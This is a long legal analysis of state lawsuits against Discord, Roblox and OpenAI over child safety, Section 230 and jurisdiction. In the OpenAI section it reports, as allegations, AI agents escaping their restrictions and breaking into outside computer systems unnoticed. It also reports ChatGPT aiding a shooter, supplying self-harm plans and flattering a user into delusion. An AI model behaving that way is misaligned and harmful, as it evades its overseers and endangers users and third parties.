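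Arkansas sued Discord and Roblox in a single case. Its attorney general, Tim Griffin, said that Roblox "left the front door unlocked" and Discord "handed predators a private room" (Arkansas Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Griffin Sues Roblox and Discord*). The state filed in Los Angeles, claiming public nuisance and deceptive trade practices (Arkansas Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Damages*, 2026). Both companies have their headquarters in California, so filing there probably avoids a dispute over whether an Arkansas court has jurisdiction over them. Both deny the allegations (Vrbin, *Arkansas sues Roblox and Discord, accusing platforms of putting children at risk*, 2026).

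| State | Suit filed | Main complaint about Discord | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 17 April 2025 | Message filter that skipped friends; open friend requests | No judgment reported |
| Nevada | 5 May 2026 | No age verification; weak moderation; adult strangers can contact children | No judgment reported |
| Texas | 22 May 2026 | Adults can lie about their age; users must turn on the content filter themselves | Temporary injunction, 23 July 2026 |
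| Arkansas | June 2026 | Private chat that predators use after meeting children on Roblox | No judgment reported |
| Florida | 15 October 2026 | False safety claims; poor age verification; safety measures not enforced | No judgment reported |

#### The Texas order

Texas is the only state with a reported court order against Discord. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued the company in Collin County, near Dallas, after a roughly seven-month investigation. He objected that users had to turn on a filter for mature content, which put "the burden on the less technically sophisticated users", according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Becomes Latest State to Sue Discord Over Child Safety* (2026).

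At a two-day hearing, four Texas parents testified about the abuse or exploitation of their children. On 23 July the judge gave Discord 90 days to extend its British protections to Texas and told it to report its progress to Paxton's office every 30 days. The order lasts until the final judgment.

The judge evidently found Texas's evidence strong enough to order changes before a trial. The order also makes it hard for Discord to argue that the protections are impractical, since the company already offered them in Britain. But the order does not establish that Discord deceived anyone or that the missing protections caused the abuse the parents described.

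Texas also got less than it wanted. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the state had asked for age verification for all users under the SCOPE Act, a 2023 state law on protecting minors online. The terms KTBB listed require an age check only for adult-only spaces and for turning off the content filter. Courts have blocked parts of the SCOPE Act as too vague, and Paxton is relying on the rest. Florida's reported claims against Discord do not rely on a comparable law about minors, so a Florida judge could not simply copy the Texas judge's reasoning.

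The 90 days ended on 21 October, six days after Florida sued. If Discord met the deadline in Texas but had not yet extended the protections elsewhere, 14-year-olds in Texas would have protections that those in Florida lacked. Uthmeier could then make the same argument about Texas that Paxton had made about Britain. If Discord has completed its worldwide launch, Florida will have less need for a court order, and its case will focus more on penalties for past conduct.

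### The case against Roblox

In its first subpoena to Roblox, in April 2025, Florida asked how the company markets itself to children, checks ages and moderates chat. The state has demanded, among other records, a list of every report in which a user or parent alleged abuse or grooming, according to ClickOrlando (2025). The list could show how long Roblox took to act and whether it left accounts open after several families had reported them.

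Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of Roblox in October 2025 and filed the civil suit on 11 December without waiting for charges, saying he would use "all tools in the toolbox". The state sued in Baker County, a rural county west of Jacksonville in the Eighth Judicial Circuit (Costeines, 2025, *James Uthmeier Sues Roblox for Misrepresenting Platform Safety, Failure to Protect Children*).

Florida alleges that predators groom children on Roblox before moving them to apps such as Snapchat and Discord. According to The Capitolist's *Florida Sues Roblox, Alleging Platform Enables Child Exploitation*, the state describes several Florida cases in which adults met children through Roblox and then coerced, abducted or assaulted them. The state says Roblox resisted stronger parental controls, spent too little on moderation and introduced voice chat that it could not monitor. It calls the company's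 claims of robust safety measures "false and deceptive".

In the 76-page complaint, Florida asks for civil penalties and an order requiring "real age verification", limits on children's contact with adults and tighter screening of user-created games, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida AG sues Roblox, claiming it misled parents*. The state also wants restitution. Screening games would mainly reduce children's exposure to adult content, not their contact with predators.

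#### The settlements with other states

Roblox settled with three other states in April 2026. Florida's suit was still pending later that month, as were those of Iowa, Nebraska, Tennessee and Texas, according to Claims Journal's *Roblox Settles With States for $35.8 Million Over Child Safety* (2026). No later settlement or ruling in Florida's case has been reported.

Claims Journal (2026) lists settlements of $12.5 million for Nevada, $12.2 million for Alabama and $11.1 million for West Virginia. *Attorney General Ford Announces Legal Agreement with Roblox* (Nevada Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives $10 million for Nevada, but this is only the part that will pay for activities to get children away from screens. The three totals are close even though Alabama has almost three times West Virginia's population, so they are a poor guide to what Florida might receive.

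Roblox promised to verify all users' ages and to limit adults' ability to contact people under 16. These terms cover two of the three changes that Florida wants. They also address the gap in Discord's British measures, because an adult cannot avoid the check by staying out of adult spaces. But the protection depends on the checks being accurate. If a face scan wrongly puts a 25-year-old in a group of teenagers, other users may trust him more than they would have without the scan.

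Roblox admitted no wrongdoing in the Nevada agreement, so Florida cannot treat it as proof of liability. The Alabama agreement could complicate Florida's negotiations. It entitles Alabama to any better terms that Roblox later accepts with another state, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Announces 12.2 Million Settlement with Roblox* (2026), so Roblox might have to give Alabama the same concessions it gives Florida. The clause covers terms that Roblox agrees to, so an order that Florida won at trial might not trigger it.

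### Would better safeguards have prevented the crimes?

Florida's cases against both companies depend on why the abuse happened. A safety tool may not have worked as intended, or the company may have promised more than the tool could do. Some offenders might have evaded any reasonable safeguard. The explanation can differ from child to child.

The best public evidence, most of it from New Jersey, supports the view that Discord promised too much. If New Jersey is right about the default setting, Discord designed its filter to ignore messages from "friends", even though an adult who wants to exploit a child online will often start by becoming a friend. A parent who had read that Discord scanned private messages would probably not have guessed that the filter skipped those from friends. A court can check the allegation by comparing what Discord told the public with the setting it used at the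 time.

Florida would not have to prove for its deception claim that a better filter would have stopped any particular crime. But misleading statements from before October 2022 may be too old under FDUTPA's four-year limit. Florida would also need equally specific statements from Roblox, because courts often treat general praise, such as a claim to have "robust" safety measures, as advertising that no reasonable customer takes literally.

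The evidence that poor design caused the abuse is less complete. Discord's British protections show that it could have done more, but not how much abuse they prevent. A separate inbox might stop a child from answering a stranger on impulse. It would help less if the child had already spent a week playing Roblox with that person and was expecting the message. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing how reports of abuse changed among British and American teenagers after Discord introduced the protections in Britain.

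Paxton's office says that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received almost 500,000 reports of suspected child exploitation on Discord in 2025. That is about one report for every 400 monthly users, although several reports can concern the same person. US law requires platforms to report apparent child abuse material that they discover, so a company that searches harder will report more. The figure suggests a serious problem, but it cannot by itself show that Discord was careless.

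The details of the eight Florida incidents matter more. If a mother had reported a man to Discord, and the company had done nothing before he exploited another child, that would be strong evidence of negligence. The state's case would be weaker if a man with no history of complaints had opened an account, lied about his age and deceived a child within days. It would be weaker still if the offender was a coach who already knew the child and could have sent the same messages by text. The child would have learned nothing new about him from an age check.

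For now, the claim that Discord overstated its protections looks stronger than the claim that it caused these crimes. The records of complaints that Florida demanded in March could change that, especially if they show that Discord received warnings about the same offenders and left their accounts open.

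## The suit against OpenAI and the request to halt new models

Florida accuses Discord and Roblox of letting dangerous adults reach children. Its suit against OpenAI instead concerns what ChatGPT tells users, both adults and children, and does not rely on HB 3. Florida has also asked for a broader pretrial order against OpenAI than it has sought against any other company. The order would, among other things, halt new AI models that lack independent safeguards.

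### From inquiry to lawsuit

Uthmeier opened his first inquiry into OpenAI in April 2026 and soon widened it to possible criminal charges (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). The shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people and injured six, prompted the inquiry. State prosecutors had read the ChatGPT logs of Phoenix Ikner, the student whom Florida identifies as the gunman (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Florida alleges that he asked ChatGPT how many people he would have to kill to become notorious and when the student union was busiest. It also alleges that, minutes before the shooting, ChatGPT explained how to operate his handgun.

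A criminal case on these facts would be difficult. To convict someone of helping with another person's crime, Florida prosecutors generally must prove that the helper intended the crime to happen. ChatGPT's answers do not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting or even knew about the conversation. A civil claim such as negligence does not require proof of intent.

Florida filed the civil suit on 1 June. It was the first by a state against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged failings, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The Florida Attorney General's Office named five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, the chief executive, in its 83-page *Complaint* (2026). Lawyers for the state and from Keller Postman, a private firm, signed it. Florida wants a jury trial, civil penalties, permanent injunctions, and damages, including triple and punitive damages.

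The complaint links ChatGPT to a second Florida case, the 2026 killing of two University of South Florida graduate students. The state alleges that the suspect asked the chatbot how to dispose of bodies. Many of the complaint's other examples are from outside Florida, including a teenager's death in Texas, a killing in Maine and a mass shooting in British Columbia. These cases can help show what OpenAI knew about the risks, but the state still has to prove harm in Florida.

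### The ten counts

The complaint contains ten counts, or separate legal claims, which fall into five groups.

| Type of claim | Counts | What Florida alleges | Includes Altman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection (FDUTPA) | I to IV | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices; taking children's data without parental consent | Yes |
| Negligence | V and VI | Careless or reckless design, testing and warnings | Yes |
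| Product liability | VII and VIII | A defective design and inadequate warnings | Yes |
| Fraud | IX | Falsely claiming that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers | No |
| Public nuisance | X | Harm to public health and safety | Yes |

#### Deceptive and unfair practices

To support its deception claim, Florida cites a company post saying that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." It also cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm but don't mention that it makes mistakes. The state further argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language falsely suggests that it has human qualities.

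The post about teenagers is Florida's best example, because a court can compare it with what the default settings did. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is much vaguer, and a judge may treat it as ordinary promotion. Florida also cites a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI wrote that its GPT-4 model might give advice on committing crimes. The report shows that the company knew of the risk, but OpenAI can also cite it as proof of disclosure. Florida would answer that few parents read technical reports before letting a child use an app.

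A practice can be unfair without a false statement, but it must cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. Florida objects to weak age checks, features that encourage prolonged use, and inadequate safety testing. The state says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, so OpenAI will have many benefits to cite, such as help with algebra or a small business.

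Florida's evidence of harm to teenagers varies in quality. One survey it cites found that 72% of teenagers had used AI for companionship at least once, but that figure includes other companies' chatbots. In a more relevant test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, researchers posing as teenagers found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. The test shows what the chatbot could produce at the time, but not how often real teenagers received such answers. In another study, people who used ChatGPT more over four weeks were lonelier, but lonelier people may have used it more.

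Count II accuses OpenAI of unconscionable practices. Florida itself says that unconscionability requires both a lack of meaningful choice and contract terms that unreasonably favour one side. Users have to accept OpenAI's terms as they are, but for the second requirement Florida points to misleading safety claims and missing safeguards, which are not contract terms. Count II therefore looks like the weakest of the four FDUTPA counts.

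#### Negligence and product liability

FDUTPA excludes claims for personal injury or death, so Florida probably cannot use it to recover damages for the shooting. The negligence and product liability counts help cover such harm, but as in the Discord suit, the state must show that it may sue over other people's injuries. Florida argues that the attorney general may bring such claims whenever the public interest requires it.

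Count V alleges ordinary negligence in designing and testing ChatGPT and in warning users. Count VI alleges gross negligence, which requires the state to show that the defendants consciously disregarded a serious danger. That showing could also support punitive damages. Florida relies heavily on the 2024 launch of GPT-4o, a model that could handle text, images and sound. The state alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week to launch the day before Google released a rival model.

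Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Florida argues that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary users expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have built a safer version. The complaint is vague about what that version would be. It proposes a chatbot "without the harm-causing features" and more safety testing, but testing is not a design. Florida would do better to identify a specific change, such as ending conversations about planned violence, and show that it would have worked.

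Count VIII alleges that OpenAI failed to warn about risks including self-harm, violence and dependence. A clear warning might have led a parent to supervise a 14-year-old more closely, but it probably would not have stopped a gunman who was looking for exactly the information he received.

#### Fraud and public nuisance

The fraud claim covers only OpenAI's assurances about teenagers. Under Florida law, the state must show that OpenAI knew these assurances were false. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" would not meet that requirement. The state must also show that people relied on the assurances, whereas under FDUTPA it can point to how a reasonable consumer would have understood them.

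Count X alleges that all the conduct in the other nine counts is a public nuisance under Florida's nuisance statutes and the common law. The state describes the harm broadly, including violence, eating disorders, addiction and cognitive decline. That breadth gives the state a basis to request sweeping changes, but also makes the nuisance harder to define and to end with a single order.

### The case against Altman

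To hold Altman personally liable, Florida must show that he took part in the wrongdoing himself, because a chief executive is not liable for everything a company does. The state alleges that he decided which ChatGPT features went into production and directed the company's safety policies. Its most specific allegation is that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o.

If Florida can prove this with emails or testimony, it will have evidence of a decision Altman made himself. It would still need to connect that decision to harm in Florida. The complaint names five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", but Ikner is not one of them, and the complaint does not identify the model he used. A rushed test in 2024 matters much less to the university shooting if he was using a different model, or if a longer test would have missed the problem.

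Florida also alleges that Altman misled OpenAI's board about safety reviews. It says he told directors in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, and they later learned that it had not approved some of them. This is relevant because it concerns how he handled safety checks. The complaint's long account of his earlier career is less useful, because claims that colleagues at previous companies found him deceptive do not show that he deceived ChatGPT users. Courts also generally do not let a party use someone's character to prove what he did on a particular occasion. Much of this material comes from a *New Yorker* article, so the state will need witnesses or documents to prove it.

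The state quotes Altman's past warnings that AI could end the world as evidence that he knew the technology was dangerous. But someone can believe that a future AI system might escape human control without knowing that a current chatbot will encourage a suicidal teenager.

Florida leaves Altman out of the fraud count, even though it accuses him of dishonesty throughout the complaint. It names him in the deception count and quotes his description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Altman made that statement to the public himself, but he could argue that it was promotional exaggeration.

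Altman may also argue that a Florida court has no power over him because he lives in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court held that the chief executive of the company behind 7-Eleven could not be sued in Florida merely for decisions he had made for the company elsewhere. The rule has an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. This gives the state a second reason to prove that Altman acted deliberately, because without such proof the court might dismiss him from the case before trial.

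### Why citing COPPA did not make the case federal

OpenAI moved the suit to federal court because Count IV refers to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA requires online services to tell parents what information they collect from children under 13, obtain verifiable consent before collecting it, and let parents review it and refuse further use. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* described the company as fighting to keep the suit from a state jury.

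COPPA applies to services directed at children and to companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. Florida says ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state and that OpenAI must have known from widespread reporting that children use it. OpenAI can reply that knowing some users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is one. Florida alleges that some children told ChatGPT their ages, and logs showing this would strengthen its case. The state also says people can use the free version without an account, so data collection begins before a child or parent has seen any terms.

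In the OpenAI case, Florida used COPPA as a standard for what counts as unfair under state law. FDUTPA allows this because breaking another law against unfair or deceptive practices can also violate FDUTPA. The state expressly gave up any federal claim, though it could have sued under COPPA in federal court, as Moody did in her 2023 case against Meta.

That choice largely determined which court could hear the case. Federal courts normally look at the claims a plaintiff has actually brought, and a reference to federal law is not enough to give them jurisdiction. In *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), families sued a drug company for negligence, arguing in part that it had broken federal labelling law. The US Supreme Court held that the case did not belong in federal court. Count IV similarly relies on a state-law right to sue but takes its standard from a federal rule.

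Under the first of two main exceptions, a federal court can hear a state claim that depends on a disputed and important federal question, if taking the case would not upset the division of work between state and federal courts. Florida argued that COPPA was only one of several theories behind its consumer claims, Breckenridge reported. That is true of the suit as a whole but less persuasive for Count IV, which depends entirely on COPPA. The better argument for state court is that applying COPPA to ChatGPT mostly means finding out what OpenAI knew and did, which a state judge can do.

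The other exception is complete preemption, in which a federal law replaces state law so fully that any claim on the subject counts as federal. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 10 September 2026) reports that the federal court found this exception did not apply and that it lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law. OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that COPPA overrides Count IV, since the act bars states from imposing inconsistent liability, but a defence of that kind is not grounds for moving the case to federal court.

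Florida had called OpenAI's grounds for removal "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the suit, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). The case returned to state court within about three and a half months of filing, much sooner than the Snap case. A company generally cannot appeal when a federal judge returns a case for lack of jurisdiction, so the suit will probably stay in Highlands County.

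### The motion of 28 September

Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction less than three weeks after Mealey's reported the remand. The table compares the state's requests, as described in *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026), with the permanent orders it had specified in June.

| Request in the September motion | Did Florida specify it in June? |
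|---|---|
| No new models without independent safety guardrails | No |
| No ChatGPT for minors in Florida | No |
| No data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Yes |
| No misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy | Largely: it asked for an end to misrepresentations about risk |
| An end to ChatGPT's human-like manner, including first-person language | Not by name, though it called this unfair and deceptive |
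| An end to prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | Not by name, though it challenged features that promote compulsive use |

The two requests that drew most attention are therefore new. This gives OpenAI an argument, because a court should generally grant before trial only the kind of order that the plaintiff could also win at the end. Florida can point to its general request in June for an order against all the practices it called unlawful, including offering ChatGPT without adequate safety testing. It could also amend the complaint.

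The halt would last until additional safety measures were in place, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026). In the motion, Florida relies partly on incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped their restrictions and broke into or tried to break into other organisations' computer systems. Some of these incidents occurred without OpenAI's knowledge, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). The June complaint concerns people who talked to ChatGPT and does not mention these incidents.

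Florida argues that OpenAI has already endorsed the idea of a halt. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," it wrote, alluding to Odysseus, whose crew tied him up so that he could not steer towards the sirens. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) reports that the state cites evidence including an OpenAI essay and an open letter from 1,300 AI workers, both of which supported enforced slowdowns if necessary. The state also quotes Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board that month and warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term".

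These statements are good evidence that people inside OpenAI take the danger seriously, and they make it harder for the company to dismiss Florida's fears as fantasy. But someone can support a slowdown across the industry without accepting a court order against OpenAI alone, which would leave its competitors free to carry on.

### Whether the requests fit the alleged harms

The request about safety claims follows most directly from the state's case. If OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT is safe by default and the evidence shows otherwise, the obvious remedy is to order OpenAI to stop or correct the claim. The judge could limit the order to particular statements, which would make it easier to enforce. The request about under-13s' data also follows closely from Count IV, provided Florida can prove OpenAI knew it was collecting children's data.

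Florida's requests to change how ChatGPT talks respond to allegations that users become attached to it or develop delusions. The state describes a Canadian man who spent weeks believing ChatGPT's assurances that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Stopping ChatGPT from saying "I" might remind such a user that he is talking to software, but the false praise did more harm, and a chatbot can flatter someone without using the first person. An order against prolonging conversations would also need careful wording, because follow-up questions can help a pupil understand a chemistry problem as well as keep a lonely teenager online at 2 a.m.

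#### Keeping minors off ChatGPT

A complete ban would protect teenagers from any harm that ChatGPT causes them, but it would also take away uses that Florida has not shown to be harmful. It would go further than HB 3, which does not restrict 16- and 17-year-olds, so the state would have to explain why a 17-year-old may have an Instagram account but may not ask ChatGPT about a history essay.

The complaint suggests less drastic measures than banning all minors. Florida objects that OpenAI does not require parents' and children's accounts to be linked and does not check users' ages. A judge could order stronger parental controls and age checks instead. A ban would also need reliable age checks.

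A ban on minors would also not have applied to Ikner, who was 20 at the time of the shooting that prompted the criminal inquiry. Limits on what ChatGPT tells people who seem to be planning violence would address the danger of such attacks more directly.

#### Stopping new models

The request to halt new models is the hardest to connect to the harms in the June complaint. The alleged deaths, delusions and addiction involved models that OpenAI had already released. Blocking new models would leave the existing ones available to adults and could delay a safer replacement. OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4o gave responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", and building a better model is one way to fix that fault.

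The halt is better suited to the incidents with AI agents, because more capable agents could do more damage if they escaped their restrictions. Florida wrote in its motion that only divine grace had kept an OpenAI agent from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid. But the state has to show that Floridians are likely, not just possibly, going to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that independent guardrails would reduce that risk. Outside safety reviewers could test whether an agent can get past its restrictions, although their tests might miss a failure.

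OpenAI had paused model training to build more safeguards, according to a headline Slashdot carried the day before the motion. This suggests that a pause is feasible and that the company saw a serious problem, but it also lets OpenAI argue that an emergency order is unnecessary. Florida would reply that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports the state's view that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology.

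Florida's court rules also require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. The phrase "third-party approved safety guardrails" leaves open who would choose the reviewers, what standard they would apply and whether a small update counts as a new model. If Florida relies on its nuisance statute, OpenAI can ask whether the state first gave the required written warnings.

### Can a Florida court stop work done elsewhere?

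The Highlands County court can hear a statewide case and issue a FDUTPA injunction that covers all of Florida. If the state proves its case, the court's ordinary powers therefore include orders that affect Florida users, such as a ban on misleading advertisements or a rule about under-13s' data.

The OpenAI companies named in the suit are all Delaware entities based in San Francisco. A court that has power over a defendant can sometimes order it to act, or stop acting, in another state. But when a company is based outside Florida, the claims generally have to be connected to what it did in Florida or aimed at Florida. Florida can show that connection for the ChatGPT service it wants to regulate, but the connection is much weaker for an experimental model that OpenAI is training elsewhere and may never release.

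The US Constitution also limits a state's power over business in the rest of the country. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that set standards for pork sold in California, even though farmers in other states had to change how they kept pigs. Florida can use this decision to defend safety standards for models sold to Floridians. The decision offers less support for a halt to development, because California regulated pork sales within the state and did not forbid farmers to raise pigs elsewhere.

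A narrower order would avoid much of this difficulty. The judge could forbid OpenAI to offer a new model in Florida until an independent reviewer had approved its safeguards. OpenAI might still delay a national launch if it did not want to exclude Florida, but that would be its own business decision. The order would protect Floridians from the risks of using a new model, but it would not prevent failures during development, such as an AI agent escaping during a test in another state.

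Either side could immediately appeal a ruling on the injunction to Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal. An appeal seems very likely if the judge grants the requested halt, because the request is so unusual.

### OpenAI's defence and its protections for teenagers

Private lawsuits over the Florida State shooting provide the clearest guide to OpenAI's defence. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026 (Joshi's *Complaint* (2026)). Madison Askins and Elizabeth Mall filed separate suits there in July that also named Altman as a defendant (Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026); Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026)).

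OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all three suits. It argued that it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a "product", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If Florida's state judge accepted the second argument, Counts VII and VIII would fail, but the negligence and deception claims could continue because neither depends on ChatGPT being a product.

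The argument about factual information is stronger for some answers than for others. Basic instructions for a handgun are public knowledge, and a university's busy hours may be too. But Florida argues that ChatGPT answered these questions in sequence, for a user who had also asked about mass shootings. A shop assistant's explanation of how a gun works would look very different if the customer had just asked how many people he must kill to become famous. The state still has to show that OpenAI could reasonably have detected the pattern and that a refusal would have made a difference.

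Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has also answered a free speech defence by arguing that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. A ruling in her case could influence how the Highlands County judge treats the same arguments.

On teenagers, OpenAI can point to the parental controls it introduced in September 2025. Parents can link their account to their child's and receive alerts in what Florida calls "limited situations". The state objects that the controls are optional. They do not protect teenagers whose parents have not linked accounts or who use ChatGPT without an account. Even parents who have linked accounts cannot ask to see what their child has told the chatbot.

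Florida's criticism is strongest for children who use ChatGPT without their parents' knowledge. If parents could read every conversation, however, a 16-year-old might stop asking about depression or sexuality, or turn to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Alerting parents only to signs of serious danger protects more of a teenager's privacy, but it works only if OpenAI detects the danger in time.

As of early December 2026, no ruling on the injunction had been reported, and the civil suit was still pending in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's Office said in its June announcement that the criminal investigation was ongoing. No charges against OpenAI or Altman had been reported since.

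## Claims, remedies and defences compared

In all six suits, Florida claims that the company misled people about safety. Only the suits against Snap and TikTok are reported to include claims under HB 3. The harms in the table are allegations, and "none reported" means that no such claim is publicly known.

| Company | Alleged harm | HB 3 claim | Deception claim | Nuisance or negligence claim | Main remedies sought |
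|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | Compulsive use; drugs and sexual content | Yes | Age ratings and safety promises | None reported | Compliance with HB 3; injunctions; penalties |
| TikTok | Compulsive use; sexual and other mature videos | Yes | Age ratings and parental tools | Public nuisance | Injunctions; penalties; damages; money to address the nuisance |
| Meta | Compulsive use; lost sleep; anxiety and eating disorders | None reported | Reassurances about safety | None reported | Penalties; before trial, age checks, time limits and fewer addictive features |
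| Roblox | Grooming and abuse; adult content | None reported | Claims of robust safety measures | None reported | Penalties; restitution; age checks; limits on adult contact |
| Discord | Sexual exploitation by adults | None reported | Statements about child safety | Both | Changes to the platform; fines; restitution |
| OpenAI | Help with violence; self-harm; dependence | No | Claims that ChatGPT is safe and reliable | Both | Penalties; damages; before trial, a halt to new models without safeguards and a ban on minors |

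The Roblox suit also relies on Florida's "protection of children in online spaces" law, according to ClickOrlando's *Florida files official lawsuit against Roblox* (2025). This 2023 statute, which is separate from HB 3, covers games and social media whose users are likely to be mostly children, and limits how those services use children's personal data. Like HB 3, it allows penalties of up to $50,000 per violation.

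### Why deception claims recur

A deception claim concerns what the company itself said, such as an app store rating or a post about safe defaults. Florida can bring one against almost any business, whether it runs a video feed, a game or a chatbot. The two main federal defences are also weakest against deception claims. Section 230 does not cover a company's own advertising, because it is not a user's post, and the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising.

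HB 3 is much narrower because it regulates accounts only on platforms that meet four conditions. One is that the platform selects content for users by algorithm. That may help explain why no HB 3 claim has emerged against Discord, where users mostly choose their own groups.

Florida reused wording from one complaint to the next when it sued OpenAI and TikTok two weeks apart. In both cases it alleged that the defendants "knew, or should have known, that the design and function" of their product would cause harm. The phrase appears in the Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI and in the TikTok passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Sued by Florida for Showing Minors ‘X-Rated’ Posts* (2026). The companies can raise quite different defences to the same theory, however, because TikTok mostly shows users other people's videos while ChatGPT writes its own replies.

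Deception claims mostly support narrow orders, as in the Meta and OpenAI cases. The broader orders depend on claims that are more vulnerable to both federal defences.

### Section 230 and product design

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The defence therefore depends on who supplied the harmful material and on whether the plaintiff blames the company for publishing it.

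*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is a clear example of a claim about design. After their sons died in a car that had exceeded 100 miles an hour, parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the case proceed. The alleged danger came from Snap's own tool and did not depend on anyone's post.

An endless feed is a harder case, because it can hold a child's attention only by showing other people's posts. In November 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the disputed features in the Oakland cases one by one. She held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, recommendation algorithms, and the lack of default time limits or of blocks on use at night and during school hours. She allowed claims over weak age verification, poor parental controls and filters that alter a user's appearance.

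Her ruling does not bind a Florida state judge, but it complicates the October motion against Meta. Florida wants time limits and protection during school and sleeping hours, which are similar to the measures she would not let plaintiffs demand. Its request for age verification is more consistent with her ruling.

The companies appealed to try to end some 2,400 federal lawsuits. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they argued Section 230 also covers a failure to warn about addictive design. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the appeal was premature and left that question undecided. The court also said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A company with only a defence may therefore have to go through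 a trial, and show jurors its internal documents, before an appeals court considers Section 230.

A Los Angeles jury has awarded a woman $6 million against Meta and Google's YouTube. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Meta has a point, since a feed needs content to hold users' attention, but the same posts might have done less harm in a feed that stopped after 20 minutes. Courts disagree about whether that difference is enough to make the claim about design rather than content.

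#### TikTok's recommended videos

Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results on whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar her mother's claims over it.

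In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting alleged that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalise the gunman. The Fourth Circuit, which covers South Carolina and nearby states, held that arranging and recommending posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 protected Meta.

A Florida state judge may find either decision persuasive. Under *Anderson*, Florida's best evidence is the mature content that TikTok showed, without a search, to test accounts registered as 13-year-olds. Videos that investigators found by searching for a slang term are weaker evidence, because the Third Circuit did not decide whether the result would have been the same if the girl had searched for the challenge herself.

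The age-rating claim largely avoids this dispute. The videos would help prove that the rating was false, but the rating would still be TikTok's own statement. The HB 3 claim also concerns TikTok's own conduct in giving accounts to children. The Eleventh Circuit used similar reasoning in October when it held that Section 230 did not override Georgia's limits on using children's data for advertising.

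#### Discord's private messages

An older case, *Doe v. America Online* (2001), supports Discord's defence and binds Florida trial judges. A mother sued AOL after a man used its chat rooms to market sexual images of her 11-year-old son. The Florida Supreme Court held that Section 230 barred her negligence claims. Florida's negligence claim against Discord will face the same objection if it amounts to an argument that the company should have monitored or removed predators' messages.

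Florida can try to avoid that result by concentrating on age checks and default settings. The private plaintiff suing Discord and Meta in California has taken this approach. She says predators groomed her on Discord at 15 and on Instagram at 17, and her complaint describes the services as defective products. Stan reported that none of its six claims is about publishing content.

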